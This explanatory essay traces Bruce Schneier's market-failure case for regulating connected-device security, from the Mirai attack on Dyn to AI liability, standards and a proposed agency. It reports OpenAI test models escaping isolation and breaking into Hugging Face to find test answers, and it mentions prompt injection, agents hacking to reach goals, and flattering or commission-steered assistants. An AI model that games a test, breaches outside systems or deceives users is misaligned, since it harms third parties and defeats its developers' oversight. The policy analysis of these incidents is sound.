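# Bruce Schneier's security market failure argument and its extension to AI regulation

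## Why markets leave connected devices insecure

Bruce Schneier is an American security technologist who has taught at the Harvard Kennedy School. In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, he argues that markets will not make internet-connected products secure, and that governments therefore have to intervene.

Connected devices, known collectively as the Internet of Things, are everyday objects with a computer and a network connection inside, from thermostats and webcams to cars and pacemakers. The consultancy Gartner put their number at 8.4 billion in 2017, a figure Schneier cites in the book's *Endnotes*. Many are easy to break into. *Security and the Internet of Things*, Schneier's February 2017 essay summarizing the book's argument, describes a researcher who tested 30 home routers and broke into half.

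Engineers know how to do better. The software that flies airliners is reliable, but it is slow and expensive to write. Schneier's explanation for the gap is mainly economic, and it runs as follows:

1. Buyers reward features and low prices, so a company that spends its money on security loses ground to one that does not.
2. Buyers cannot judge security, so even those who want it cannot reliably pay for it.
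3. Much of the harm from an insecure device falls on people who neither made it nor bought it.
4. Therefore neither the buyer nor the seller pays for security.

Schneier's 2007 essay *Information Security and Externalities* describes how a software company weighs the costs of security. Better security requires extra developers, fewer features and a later release, while weaker security leads to patching costs, occasional bad headlines and perhaps some lost sales. It is therefore cheaper to ship early and accept the bad press. Makers of cheap devices face the same choice with thinner margins. Their teams, often offshore contractors, lack security expertise because nobody will pay for it, and many of their products cannot be patched. Microsoft, Apple and Google, by contrast, test their code and fix flaws quickly, and Schneier grants that they compete partly on security. His claim is strongest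 for low-margin devices that people buy once and forget.

Buyers could give sellers a reason to make secure products by demanding them, but they cannot tell which products are secure. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer does not. The economist George Akerlof's standard example is the used car. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will not pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars withdraw from the market and the lemons remain. Schneier found the same problem with encrypted USB memory sticks in *How Security Companies Sucker Us With Lemons* (2007). The manufacturers used the same encryption algorithms and made the same claims, and even he could not say which stick was better. Firewalls, the programs that filter network traffic, had the same problem. More than a hundred competed in the late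 1980s and early 1990s, and those that succeeded were easy to set up and did not annoy people, he wrote in *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007).

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it. A hacked webcam that floods a stranger's website with traffic imposes such a cost, which Schneier compares to "invisible pollution". In his 2007 essay on externalities, he used the word more loosely, to cover the money customers spend protecting themselves from bad software. A reader, Peter Pearson, commented that a cost the buyer bears is not external to the purchase. Pearson was right about the definition, and Schneier's later version of the argument avoids the problem because the victims are outsiders.

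Market power is a company's ability to set terms that customers must accept because they lack good alternatives. Schneier gives the example of the Keurig coffee maker, whose computer could force its owner to buy a particular brand of coffee. US copyright law protected this restriction by making it a crime to bypass such software locks. Companies have used the same provision to threaten researchers who expose flaws in their devices, so buyers know even less about what they are buying.

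Any of these conditions can lead to a market failure, in which buyers and sellers acting in their own interest leave society worse off than it could be. A small example is a home router that causes damage costing more than its maker would have spent to secure it.

### The attack on Dyn

On October 21, 2016, Twitter, Netflix, PayPal, Amazon and other large sites went down or worked only intermittently for several hours, Infosecurity Magazine reported. An attacker had overwhelmed Dyn, a New Hampshire company that ran part of the domain name system, the directory that turns a web address into the numerical location of a server. With Dyn offline, browsers could not find the sites, although nobody had broken into the sites themselves.

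The attacker used a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it has no capacity left for real users. Less than four weeks later, in his *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing* (2016), Schneier compared it to tricking tens of thousands of people into ordering pizzas for the same house. The traffic came from webcams, video recorders and similar devices. Mirai, malware that three college students had written, exploited factory passwords that owners had never changed and joined the devices into a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. Schneier told Congress that the attack might have used millions of devices. Next TV's *House Drills Down on IoT Cybersecurity*, a report on the same hearing, put the number at about 150,000 of the roughly 1.5 million infected devices. According to Dark Reading, the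 attacker, a minor who pleaded guilty four years later, had been aiming at Sony's PlayStation Network.

Neither the owners of those cameras nor their makers had any reason to pay for a repair. The cameras had been cheap and still worked, and nothing about them showed that they had taken part in an attack. The owners did not know the victims and had lost nothing. The makers had already been paid and had moved on to newer models, and their customers had only ever asked for features and a good price. For many of the devices, the only fix was to throw them out. Schneier estimated that people keep video recorders for ten years and refrigerators for twenty-five, so the vulnerable devices would stay online for a long time. By the time he testified, more than a dozen botnets were exploiting the same flaw.

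Suppose a company sells 1,000,000 cameras with a security flaw that would cost $3 per camera to fix, or $3 million in all. The flaw hardly affects buyers, so each values the fix at $0.10, or $100,000 in total. The fix would also prevent $20 million of harm that outsiders would otherwise be certain to suffer. Its total benefit to society is therefore $20.1 million, for a net gain of $17.1 million.

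The company can add at most $0.10 to the price, so installing the fix would lose it $2.90 per camera, or $2.9 million in total. If it added the full $3, buyers would choose a rival's cheaper camera without the fix. Even $0.10 is optimistic, since buyers who cannot verify the fix have little reason to pay for it. So the company doesn't install the fix, and outsiders lose $20 million. Both sides would do better if the outsiders together paid the company, say, $5 million to install it. The company would come out $2.1 million ahead and the outsiders $15 million ahead.

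### When the computer controls the car

Schneier called the Dyn attack benign in many ways, since nobody died and nothing broke, but he worried about the same incentives applying to machines that can hurt people. In his *New Book Announcement* (2018), he wrote that security practice had always rested on the assumption that computers were "fundamentally benign", so even a terrible breach would affect only data. Unlike a spreadsheet crash, which loses some work, a pacemaker crash can kill the patient.

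By 2018 Schneier could cite several cases. In 2015 researchers remotely disabled a Jeep that a journalist was driving on a highway, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles that year to fix a software flaw. Other researchers had found serious vulnerabilities in St. Jude Medical's implantable heart devices. These were demonstrations, but in 2016 hackers, presumably Russian, carried out a real attack on Ukraine's power grid.

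Software companies usually release products early and patch them when something goes wrong. That works only if people can recover from the failure, which they may not if it causes physical harm. Makers of aircraft and medical devices instead test at length and seek government approval before they sell anything. The two practices conflict once those products contain networked computers. Schneier notes that some medical systems cannot take security patches because a patch would void their approval. Attacks on connected devices also scale in a way that burglary does not. Burglars mainly threaten homes near where they live, but a flaw in one car's software may be present in every car of that model, and one skilled attacker can write a tool that many others use.

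The February 2017 essay treats all these machines as one problem, though the economics differ. The person most at risk from a hacked pacemaker is its wearer, who would pay for a safe one, so the externality is small. The obstacle is that the wearer cannot tell a safe pacemaker from an unsafe one. A power station is more like the camera, because a blackout hurts people who had no say in what equipment the operator bought.

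Schneier also expected a fatal accident to push governments into hasty rules. He wanted them to work out better policies beforehand, including minimum standards, liability and a new agency.

### Does an externality prove a market failure?

The strongest objection to the diagnosis came from Eli Dourado, before the Dyn attack. Writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, Dourado (2012) called it "a colossal error" to infer a market failure from every externality. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* says a market failure exists only when people fail to make a possible trade that would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The $5 million deal in the camera example would be such a trade, but Dourado argues that people often do strike these deals or find a substitute for them.

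The theory comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops. If their rights are clear and bargaining costs little, one of them will pay for a fence whenever it costs less than the lost crops, regardless of which one the law holds responsible. Economists used to cite bees and apple orchards as a textbook market failure, because they thought each side benefited from the other without paying. Then Steven Cheung talked to the farmers and learned that they routinely paid beekeepers for pollination. Where bargaining costs too much, a single owner may settle the matter instead. For example, a bar owner who can charge more under one smoking rule than another has an incentive to pick the rule that customers value most.

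Dourado applied this reasoning to botnets. An internet provider is in the bar owner's position because it serves both infected and uninfected customers and bears the cost if it handles them badly. Security staff at different providers know one another, ask each other for help and put pressure on those who let abuse continue. The cheapest remedy may be for the targets to protect themselves. When attackers hit a Georgian newspaper during the 2008 war with Russia, it moved to Blogger, which runs on Google's much larger infrastructure. In the invented camera example, if the outsiders could avoid all $20 million of harm by spending $1 million on sturdier hosting, they would do so without a law requiring it, and the $3 million fix would be a waste.

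Dourado's arguments only partly fit the Dyn attack. Dyn and its customers could not have bargained with the device owners directly, because they could not identify them beforehand and the owners did not know they were involved. Even a deal with the owners of the 150,000 devices that took part would not have been enough, because the attacker could have used other infected devices. Paying manufacturers to make safer cameras seems more practical, but each website has an incentive to let others pay, since safer cameras would protect every site. The providers' informal network did not prevent the attack. Self-defence is Dourado's best remaining argument, but Dyn was itself a specialist whose service many large companies shared, and they went down together. A site could still have paid for a second provider as a backup.

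The Dyn case therefore answers much of the objection, but it does not establish the total harm, which must exceed the cost of the fix to show that the devices needed fixing. Sony put its lost revenue at $2.7 million, according to TheGamer. Spread over 1.5 million infected devices, that is $1.80 each, less than the $3 fix in the invented example. The total harm per device must be higher, because Sony was only one victim and the same devices could join many other attacks, but it is unclear how much higher.

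Operators of power stations and pipelines do not always take every precaution worth taking, even though the equipment and income they would lose in an attack give them a strong motive to prevent one. If they took every such precaution, the further harm to outsiders would be no reason to demand more, which is why Dourado's case looks better here at first. Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel carrier, had plenty of its own money at stake when ransomware halted its operations in 2021, and the shutdown led to emergency declarations in 17 states. Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, blame the company for insufficient security measures.

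In a blog post about the paper, Dourado wrote that the point was "not that there is literally zero market failure", but that advocates of cybersecurity regulation had not shown one. More than a decade later, Healey and colleagues, who accept that the failures are real, still found the evidence thin. They describe the literature as "mostly consisting of anecdotes and examples", too little to justify how much policymakers rely on it. Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, had similarly complained that few studies measure the gap between the risks a business has reason to reduce and the risks that society needs it to reduce. Healey and colleagues want regulators to name the particular failure that a new rule is meant to correct and to produce evidence that it exists.

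## Does the same market failure exist in AI?

Schneier extended the argument to AI in *AI and Trust*, a talk he published in December 2023, which distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust is based on knowing someone's character and intentions, as with a friend. Social trust is confidence that a stranger or an organization will behave reliably, and it rests mainly on laws and security technology. For example, someone who mails a package across town instead of asking a friend to carry it trusts the postal system, and need not know anyone who works in it.

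People already confuse the two when they treat companies as friends, and Schneier expects chatbots that talk like people to make the mistake more common. He calls online services "double agents" because they seem to work for their users while also working for their corporate owners, as when a search engine puts paid links first. He thinks AI will be worse, since an assistant will know far more about its user and can slip a sales pitch into a conversation. Someone who asks it for a hotel cannot tell whether it picked the best deal or the hotel that paid a commission.

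Suppose a traveller would enjoy one hotel $30 more than another at the same price, but the worse hotel pays the AI company $10 per booking. If the assistant recommends the worse one, the company gains $10 and the traveller loses $30. Both would do better if the traveller paid the company $15 for honest advice. But the traveller can't check that the advice is honest, so has no reason to pay for it. This is the used-car problem again, and it hurts the customer, whereas the insecure camera mostly hurt outsiders.

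Schneier's (2025) June version in *Communications of the ACM* adds a second way for AI to work against its users, which is that somebody hacks it. He expects the main problem to be integrity, meaning that data and software are correct, complete and free of tampering. Stickers on a road sign that fool a self-driving car are an integrity attack. So is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model reads, and the model cannot distinguish them from legitimate data. An attacker would rather change an AI's advice to a trade negotiator than read it or shut the system down.

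Schneier had already said in his 2023 talk that the market would not provide trustworthy AI. In the 2025 version, he adds that companies "will under-invest in security to protect our interests", repeating the central claim of his 2018 book. He infers this from the profit motive and offers no figures, so his argument depends on whether the conditions that kept cameras insecure also hold for AI.

### Harm to outsiders

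In June 2026, Schneier warned in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that AI agents, models that act on their own, would pursue goals by means their users never intended. An agent told to book a sold-out flight might hack the airline. He added that, as far as anyone knew, AI had "not done any of this yet".

Within weeks it had done something very similar. From July 9 to July 13, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and the models went looking for the answers to the test. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test.

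The damage was small, but the victim, Hugging Face, still had to clean up. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials with help from outside specialists. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens, which passed some of the work on to them. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker blocked them, so they used a free Chinese model instead.

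Hugging Face could not say whose models had attacked it. OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent. He asked OpenAI to publish a record of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences, The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported. The $100 million was not an estimate of the damage, and he did not sue. Others sued OpenAI in September, in a case the company calls without merit, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

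OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated the unreleased model involved, brought in outside reviewers and imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Its review found that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, says that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious failures to contain agents by late August. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, say that government websites in Australia and the United States were also affected, and cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

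Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so its losses are an externality in the strict sense. Unlike the harm done by the cameras, these losses occurred without anyone buying anything. MacCarthy and Beier stress that the danger arose during development, before any outsider had access to the models. That makes it more like smoke from a factory than a defect in a product, and buyers could not have prevented it by choosing more carefully.

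OpenAI's response suggests that it could have taken more precautions beforehand, and that they would have slowed its research. It is harder to say whether they would have been worth it. OpenAI describes its test environment as highly isolated, and the models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. The profit motive also cannot be the whole problem, because the UK institute failed too, and it is a government body with no product to sell. Part of the problem is that nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably do what their developers intend.

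Products already on sale can harm outsiders too. The legal scholar Noam Kolt gives an example much closer to the camera case in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, an article on large-scale risks from AI. A programmer buys an AI tool that writes computer code, the tool produces code with a security hole, and the people who later use the finished software suffer most. They may never have heard of the tool's developer, and they would struggle to prove that the developer was responsible, since the programmer should have checked the code. Each may also have lost too little to make a claim worthwhile.

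### What buyers can judge

Customers can judge some aspects of an AI model better than they can judge a webcam's security. They notice when an assistant cannot use email or keeps mixing up facts. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write that developers have worked hard on such failures, and that models have become better at using tools and staying within their guardrails. But models, they add, still flatter users and answer confidently when they have no basis for doing so.

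This is probably because users enjoy the flattery. Someone who learned that a USB stick's encryption was worthless would want a better stick, but a user who knows an AI is flattering them may still prefer it. Telling buyers more about the product, the obvious cure for an information asymmetry, might therefore do little to reduce flattery.

Security is harder to judge. Kolt points out that programmers may be unable to tell whether AI-written code is secure, in which case they will not pay more for a tool that writes safer code. In his June essay, Schneier says there is no technical way to verify an AI system's integrity, and that companies keep secret the trade-offs they make between safety and performance. Outsiders can check some claims. Schneier mentions a UK group that tested a public OpenAI model and found it as powerful as Mythos, which Anthropic had called too dangerous for general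 release. But testing a model's capabilities does not show how it will behave in use.

Akerlof's used-car dealer knows which cars are lemons, but an AI developer may not know its own product's flaws. OpenAI did not expect its models to attack Hugging Face, and people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that it had not noticed the days-long hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity. On either account, requiring the company to disclose everything it knew before the test would not have warned anybody. Buyers of AI thus face two problems, since developers withhold some of what they know and are unaware of other flaws.

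### Do developers have a reason to care?

The analogy with cameras is weakest here because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are few, rich and famous. Most owners of the cameras in the Dyn attack could not have named the manufacturer, let alone punished it. OpenAI, by contrast, was preparing to sell shares to the public when its models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's handling of the breach was likely to affect the initial share price. If so, OpenAI's owners bear some of the cost of the harm to Hugging Face even without a court order.

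Some developers also appear to give up revenue for safety. Anthropic released Mythos only to selected organizations, saying the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Schneier called the announcement "obviously self-serving", and it did advertise the model's power, but Anthropic was still turning customers away. Kolt, writing soon after ChatGPT appeared, acknowledged that the leading companies employed safety teams, but thought the teams' resources were small compared with those spent on making models more capable.

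Competition, however, discourages testing. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to delay a release for more testing. If both delay, each earns $10 billion. If only one delays, it earns $5 billion and its rival earns $13 billion. If neither delays, accidents reduce their earnings to $8 billion each. Each developer earns more by skipping the extra tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and each earns $2 billion less than if both had delayed. Unlike the camera maker, which never wanted to fix its product, these developers would like to test theirs but cannot afford to do so alone.

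Kolt argues that real developers face this kind of pressure, because being first brings money, prestige and scientific credit. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Meta rushed to catch up. Axios reported that the week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for the speedy rollout of its latest model. That fits the theory, although OpenAI said the same week that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the breach.

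The size of the possible harm weakens the incentive further. Kolt notes that a flaw in widely used software could cause more damage than any one company or insurer could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would therefore reject a $3 billion precaution that removed the risk, even if the law made it liable for all the damage.

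Reputation therefore works best for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which was embarrassing, traceable and small enough for OpenAI to survive. It works less well for damage that nobody can trace or that is great enough to destroy the company.

### From insecurity to concentrated power

In 2018 Schneier's main complaint was that nobody had to pay for insecurity. In his 2026 essays with Sanders, his main complaint is that a few companies are becoming too rich and powerful. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls this concentration "the greatest existential risk facing society today". Schneier and Sanders believe AI companies want to capture the value that entire industries create, from software to legal services, and will use the money to get their way in politics.

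Schneier and Sanders also distrust what AI companies say about safety. Political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposing sides of the issue in a New York congressional primary. The groups linked to Anthropic favoured heavier regulation, while those linked to OpenAI wanted to keep the states out and leave regulation to slow-moving federal lawmakers. Schneier and Sanders call both positions "more marketing than principled concern about safety", because both companies profit from the idea that their products are immensely powerful.

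The essay came out on July 9, the day the break-in at Hugging Face began. A warning can be both good marketing and true, so the companies' motives are not enough to judge how dangerous their models are. Schneier evidently agrees that the danger is real. On August 3 he asked why the US government was not charging OpenAI with a crime, and said that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

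The August essay on technology and capitalism explains the new emphasis with the example of a doctor who gets an AI assistant. The doctor could spend the time saved with patients, or managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. Schneier and Sanders say market incentives will determine which happens, and they doubt that good intentions can resist them. In another essay that month, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they recall that the founders of both companies had feared what Google and Meta would do with AI. In their view, the same incentives then captured OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* that AI's effect on people's control over their lives depends "mostly on the economic system in which it is embedded".

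This argument differs from the one about cameras. If one doctor with an AI assistant can treat everybody as well as five doctors did, firing the other four is not a market failure in the economist's sense. Society gets the same care at a lower cost, and the gains could in principle more than compensate the four. They probably won't be compensated, but any objection to that is about fairness. The firings become a market failure if care gets worse and patients cannot tell.

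However, concentrated power helps explain why governments leave market failures uncorrected. A company that can influence the law can make sure it never pays for the harm it does. Schneier's November essay still proposes taxing and regulating AI's external harms, but he warns that little will happen "as long as money controls politics".

The essays are less convincing about how secure the leading companies' position is. Schneier and Sanders themselves say that Chinese developers give away smaller, cheaper models, and that demand may shift towards models people run on their own devices. In June Schneier estimated that freely available models were less than a year behind the best. Customers who can switch to a cheap alternative limit what any company can charge. The leading companies may still have great political power in the meantime, because they already have the money to buy it.

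### Catastrophe as an externality

Other writers have applied the older argument about unpaid costs to much larger harms. Kolt's "black swans" are rare, extreme events that are hard to predict, such as AI causing critical infrastructure to fail. He expects companies to neglect these risks, as they do faulty code, because they profit from moving fast and bear only a fraction of the damage.

James Miller, an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, goes further in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*. He starts with a noisy bakery, whose neighbours can bargain with the owner or move away. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain, but a city government can step in. Pollution that crosses the world requires governments to cooperate, which they do badly. If the damage is also decades away, politicians have little reason to act. Politicians have even less reason if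 experts disagree about whether the damage will happen. Miller puts the risk that an uncontrollable AI kills everyone in this last group.

The people who run an AI company, unlike those who run a camera company, would be among the victims. That gives them some reason for caution, but each has only one life to lose, and billions of other people have no say. Miller adds that an employee who fears the technology may keep working on it because somebody else would otherwise take the job. One reader objected that this does not excuse a chief executive, who can move money away from making models more capable. The chief executive could reply that a rival would then take the lead, as in the example of the two developers.

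Market reasoning cannot show that the catastrophe is likely, and Miller explicitly addresses people who already believe that it might be. Healey and colleagues found too little evidence for market failures in ordinary cybersecurity, where there are decades of attacks to study, and there is far less evidence about an event that has never happened. Kolt proposes that regulators give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. That is reasonable when there is some evidence for the risk, but without a rough probability it could justify almost any rule. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a developer can lose control of its models, but it provides little evidence of how much damage they could eventually do.

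Miller tentatively proposes letting AI companies collude to slow down, which antitrust law normally forbids. He admits that the companies might become too powerful, and a reader pointed out that each would have a strong incentive to cheat. Schneier and Sanders instead call for strong antitrust enforcement and say the goal should not be to slow AI's improvement. The two diagnoses conflict because breaking up the leading companies would reduce the power of each but leave more companies in the race.

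## Liability, standards and a regulator

The company in the camera example leaves out a $3 million fix because buyers would pay only $100,000 towards it, and outsiders lose $20 million as a result. Liability, a legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, would shift some of that loss to the company. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay however careful it had been, while under negligence it would have to pay only if it had been careless. A court might well find it careless for leaving out a $3 million precaution that would have prevented $20 million of harm. Both rules give the company the same incentive here, because the fix prevents all the harm and leaves nothing to sue over.

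### How much liability is enough?

Suppose outsiders recover their full losses with probability q. Leaving out the fix saves the company $2.9 million but costs it q × $20 million in expected damages, so it installs the fix when

q × $20 million > $2.9 million,

which means when q is above 0.145. If the victims win one time in five, the company expects to pay $4 million and fixes the cameras. If they win one time in ten, it expects to pay $2 million and does not. After an attack like the one on Dyn, the chance could easily be lower still, since the victims would have to work out which devices took part and then sue manufacturers that may be abroad.

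If the company has only $2 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so it will never spend $2.9 million to avoid a lawsuit, even one it is certain to lose.

Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, captured both problems in one formula. Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, considers a company that spends x on safety and has an accident with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The accident would do harm h, the company has assets y, and victims sue with probability q. The company minimizes

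x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is whichever of h and y is smaller. The cost to society is x + p(x) × h. The company therefore spends the right amount only if it is certain to face a lawsuit and can pay in full. Otherwise it spends too little.

A minimum standard avoids both problems because a product must meet it before any harm occurs. If the government bans cameras without the fix and enforces the ban, it does not matter how much money the company has or whether victims can find it. But a regulator knows less about each product than its maker does. Suppose a second company sells a million cameras that need the same $3 million fix, but they run on private networks, so the flaw would cost outsiders only $1 million. Fixing these cameras wastes $1.9 million. A standard covering both companies still leaves society $15.2 million better off, but liability would do better if victims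 always sued and companies could always pay, because the first company would install the fix and the second would pay for the $1 million of damage instead.

In Shavell's example, there are many parties, each of which would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. The regulator does not know which are more dangerous, so it must set one standard for all. If it relies on the standard alone, it should require each party to spend about $86 on care. The table shows how the answer changes with the parties' assets and the chance that victims sue.

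| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard if combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86 |

With the higher assets and chances of a lawsuit, combining liability with a standard works better than using either alone. The standard can then be lower, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous parties do more than the standard requires. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the threat is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing.

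*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) adds that administrative cost favors liability. Courts act only after somebody suffers harm, while inspectors have to check companies that would never have caused any. Even so, a standard looks right for the flaw behind the Dyn attack, because a regulator needs no inside knowledge to see that a camera should not go online with a factory password that any attacker can look up.

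Shavell (2005) analyses another option, which is for governments to make companies carry insurance. If victims win one time in five, an insurer would charge at least $4 million to cover the unfixed cameras and very little to cover fixed ones. Even the company with $2 million would then install the fix, provided the insurer could check that it had. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, objected that the cost of a similar scheme would keep whole categories of product off the market. That would be good where the products do more harm than they are worth, but an insurer that cannot estimate a new risk may overcharge for safe products too.

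### Developers who underestimate the risk

Liability has a further weakness when companies and the public disagree about how dangerous a product is, as they do with AI. In the economics paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show that when a developer is more optimistic than society, making it pay for all the damage it actually causes does not stop it from releasing products it should hold back.

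Suppose a model is worth $2 billion to its users, and the developer can charge them that much. Society thinks there is a 10% chance that the model will do $50 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $5 billion. The developer puts the chance at 1%, for an expected loss of $0.5 billion. Even if the developer were certain to pay for all the damage, it would expect to gain $1.5 billion by releasing the model, while society would expect a net loss of $3 billion.

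The government could instead estimate the damage itself and tax the developer before release. In the paper's model, such a tax can prevent a bad final release, but it cannot ensure that the developer first tests the product on the right number of people. The right tax would depend on how optimistic the developer is, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator limit the size of the test, look at the results, and then either allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw the product. British financial regulators have let companies test new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and governments have run similar trials of self-driving cars.

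This result assumes that society's estimate of the risk is correct. If the developer in the example is right instead, a regulator that blocks the model wastes $1.5 billion. The paper also assumes that the damage comes from people using the product. A regulator that controlled only releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally.

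### A Department of Technology Policy

Schneier's first choice was liability. In *Regulation, Liability, and Computer Security* (2005), he wrote that he had argued for it for a couple of years, but he linked to an essay that preferred regulation, and he called it "worth thinking about some more". That essay compared software to the high-pressure steam engines of the 1800s. One reader, Davi Ottenheimer, noted that those engines were regulated only after more than 120 years and thousands of deaths.

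By 2017 Schneier wanted governments to make companies test their products, patch them and ship them with secure default settings, and he wanted companies to be liable when they failed to do so. He also proposed a new agency, perhaps called the Department of Technology Policy.

His reason is that the US government regulates computers according to what they are attached to. Separate agencies oversee aircraft, cars, medical devices and communications equipment. The regulator for data also depends on its use. The Federal Election Commission is responsible if somebody uses it to influence a voter, the Federal Trade Commission if somebody uses it to influence a consumer, and the Department of Education if a school uses it. Schneier says that a phone whose apps log health information, control a home's energy use and communicate with a car falls under at least four agencies, none of which has much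 expertise in the software common to all these uses.

Schneier points out that trains, cars, aircraft, radio and nuclear power each led to a new agency because they required expertise that the government lacked. But the agencies for cars and aircraft are among the separate bodies he complains about. His examples show that governments create agencies for new technologies, but not that one agency can oversee a technology found in every industry. He suggests a modest version of such an agency, modelled on government technology teams that recruit outsiders and work with existing agencies, and says that its expertise may matter more than any rules it issues.

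The libertarian magazine Reason replied that a supposed market failure usually results from a government failure. *Why We Don't Need a Department of Technology Policy* cites the copyright and computer-crime laws that deter researchers from exposing flaws, and says Congress should amend them first. Schneier also wants to protect such research, but doing so would not give a camera maker any reason to pay for strangers' losses. Reason's other objections are harder to answer: that it is unfair to compare a real market with an ideal government, that an agency that proves useless or corrupt is very hard to close, and that its rules may divert companies from better, undiscovered solutions.

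Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had made a more detailed case to a congressional subcommittee in 2009. Unlike Dourado, he accepted that insecure computers that harm other people are a market failure, but he thought liability would address it better than regulation. He argued that companies know their own businesses and that liability makes them respond to a new threat as soon as they learn of it, whereas regulations can take decades to update. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. As evidence that officials did not know what to require, he cited the government's own computers, where security rules had produced paperwork while known problems went unfixed.

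Harper admitted that it is hard to prove who caused an attack, but said that liability works mainly by giving companies an incentive to be careful, rather than through successful lawsuits. That incentive still depends on the chance of losing a lawsuit, and in the camera example it is too weak whenever that chance is below 14.5%. His point about ignorance is stronger for complicated systems than for factory passwords, which experts already knew were dangerous.

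Schneier had anticipated much of this criticism. He acknowledged that government lacks expertise and that an agency might stifle innovation or fall under the industry's control. He replied that government will get involved anyway, so the choice is "between smarter government involvement and stupider government involvement". He cited the Office of Homeland Security, which President George W. Bush created 11 days after the September 11 attacks, and which Schneier considers a rushed mistake. This is a good argument for planning before a disaster but a weaker one for a new agency, because Congress could also plan ahead by giving existing agencies more expertise.

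### Who answers for an AI agent?

For AI, Schneier and Sanders start with the deployer, the company or person that puts a model to use. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), they argue that a company should be responsible for its AI agents as it is for its employees. A newspaper is liable if its writer defames somebody, and a contract signed by a company's representative binds the company.

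They cite two court cases. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows above search results. Google argued that users can check the facts themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, but the court ruled that the summaries were an expression of Google's own business. Two years earlier, Air Canada lost a case over its refusal to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer. The airline had argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity".

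If companies were liable for their employees' mistakes but not their AI's, they could save money by replacing people with AI that does more harm. Suppose a human adviser costs a firm $100,000 a year and makes mistakes that cost clients $10,000, while an AI adviser costs $20,000 and makes mistakes that cost clients $150,000. The human is cheaper overall, at $110,000 against $170,000. But the firm would pay $110,000 for the human and only $20,000 for the AI, so it would choose the AI.

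Schneier and Sanders hope that liability will push Google to make its summaries more accurate. They also expect it may make AI doctors and lawyers unprofitable, and say they are "OK with this outcome". Ottenheimer, the reader who had commented on steam engines in 2005, attacked the essay on his blog, flyingpenguin. In *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?*, he asks why the same rule would improve one product and drive another off the market. A possible answer follows from the adviser example. If $10,000 of testing would cut the cost of the AI's mistakes to $50,000, the firm would pay for the testing and use the AI, at a total cost of $80,000. If no such improvement were possible, it would employ the human. Schneier and Sanders do not show which case applies to search summaries or to AI doctors.

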